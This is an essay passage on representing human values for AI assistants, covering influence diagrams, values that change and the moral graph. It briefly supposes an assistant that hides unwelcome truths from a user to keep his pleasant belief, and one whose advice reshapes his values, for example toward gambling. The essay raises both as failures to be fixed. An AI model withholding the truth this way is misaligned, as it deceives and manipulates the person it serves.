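Stuart Armstrong has also pointed out that people have preferences about their own beliefs and identities. A religious person may want to keep her faith, and someone may want to remain loyal to his friends. In principle, a diagram can contain a node for a belief and give it a utility. But an AI system could then gain utility by shielding the person from evidence against the belief.

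In the running club example, suppose Daniel is unfit but believes he is fit, and this belief gives him 10 points of pleasure. If he learned the truth, he would lose those 10 points and join the club, which is worth 8 points to an unfit person (20 minus 12 for the effort). Telling him therefore has a net value of −2, so the best choice in the diagram is to say nothing.

Most people would object to an assistant that did this, which suggests that the diagram is missing something they value. Daniel probably wants his belief to be true as well as pleasant. To represent this, the diagram needs a utility node with two parents, his actual fitness and his belief about it. If being wrong about his fitness subtracts more than 2 points, the assistant should tell him.

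This repair works only if the assistant knows that the user values the truth, and the user's ordinary choices may give little evidence of that. People rarely get to choose between a pleasant illusion and an unpleasant fact while knowing which is which. A designer could instead require the assistant to be honest whatever the user's utilities are, but that rule would come from a view about how assistants should behave, not from the diagram.

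### Values that change

A person's values may change because of the assistant's advice. Before any reading from his watch, the running club is worth 10 points to Daniel and the effort subtracts 12, so he should not join. Suppose he joins anyway and after a year loves running for its own sake, which adds 15 points. By his new values, joining is worth a net 13 points. Running began as a means to fitness and became a terminal value, so the diagram needs a new utility node as well as new numbers.

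An assistant that foresees this should recommend the club according to Daniel's later values, but not according to his present ones. His later approval can't be enough to justify the recommendation, because he might also come to love gambling if the assistant introduced him to it. But relying only on his present values would rule out many of the things that people are glad to have learned to enjoy. Averaging his present and later values requires a weight for each, and neither diagram specifies these weights.

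Programs such as Nielsen and Jensen's can follow preferences that change over time, but detecting a change does not show whether it was good. A diagram can at least represent what caused the change. If it has an arrow from the assistant's advice to Daniel's later utilities, the assistant can predict its own influence and tell him about it before he decides. He may expect to welcome some changes, such as coming to enjoy exercise, and to regret others.

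Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not target preferences at all, partly because preferences change and conflict across contexts. A general assistant should instead, they argue, meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected agree on. This gives a reason to reject the gambling suggestion without working out which of Daniel's future selves should count. It also moves part of the problem from learning one person's values to getting many people to agree on standards.

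### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes another structured model, the moral graph, that shows which changes in values people consider improvements. Its nodes are "values cards", short descriptions of what someone finds important in a particular kind of situation. A link from one card to another means participants judged the second value wiser than the first in that kind of situation.

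A values card describes a value in the philosopher Charles Taylor's sense, a criterion for choice that is not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it concerns something she cherishes. This distinction is close to the one between means and ends, so a values card is a natural candidate for a utility node.

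To build the graph, a language model interviews people about what matters to them in a given case, such as a parent asking how to deal with disobedient children. It turns their answers into cards, which participants then compare. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted advice. A card for that case might be about encouraging her to make her own choice or helping her find people with more life experience.

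Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts. Researchers have tested the moral graph with real participants, but they have not done so with a full influence diagram of a person's values.

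However, the trial did not measure accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues found with films that people can approve of a description that doesn't predict their choices any better. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training an AI system on the graph to later work, so the trial does not show how such a system would behave.

A moral graph has no causal links, so it cannot show that a vaccine has stopped working or that a drug changes only Daniel's heart rate. An influence diagram can show both, but it cannot represent the judgement that one set of values is wiser than another. A system could use the moral graph to help decide which utility nodes to include and the influence diagram to work out what would serve them. The system would still need numbers, because knowing that one value is wiser than another does not determine how much of one to give up for the other.

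### Would a language model be enough?

Every diagram has a limited list of variables, and people often care about things that are hard to list. A patient may want her doctors to treat her with dignity, which depends on their tone of voice, whether they knock and many other details. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress the importance of concepts like dignity, which both describe and evaluate a situation. A language model can often recognise an undignified scene without a table of its causes, so it may seem simpler to describe Miriam to a language model and ask what she would want than to draw a diagram of her values.

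Language models are also good at finding reasons in ordinary speech. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, people chose between risky options and explained their choices in their own words, and a language model classified the reasons they gave. The patterns of reasons predicted new choices at least as well as prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of decisions under risk.

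In simple cases, a diagram may add nothing. A capable language model that knew Miriam was immune to flu would probably not book her an injection, because it could reason about means and ends in words. The evidence for harder cases is less encouraging. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models usually followed a surface feature instead of the value behind earlier choices. Digital twins predicted little about what set individuals apart. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, so these results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

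An explicit diagram has the advantage that a person can correct it. If Miriam changes the utility of flu from −100 to −40, the change affects every calculation that uses it, including those about vaccines and crowded offices. If she tells a language model the same thing, it may apply the correction in one conversation but not in another. The model's written explanation of an answer is no substitute for the diagram, because the stated reason may not be what produced the answer.

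However, the diagram risks false precision. If a language model fills in the nodes and numbers, its misunderstandings go into the tables, where they may look more reliable than they are. The diagram also still leaves out some variables. A sensible compromise is to keep a small diagram for the values that matter most in a decision and let the language model propose new nodes when something the person says does not fit.
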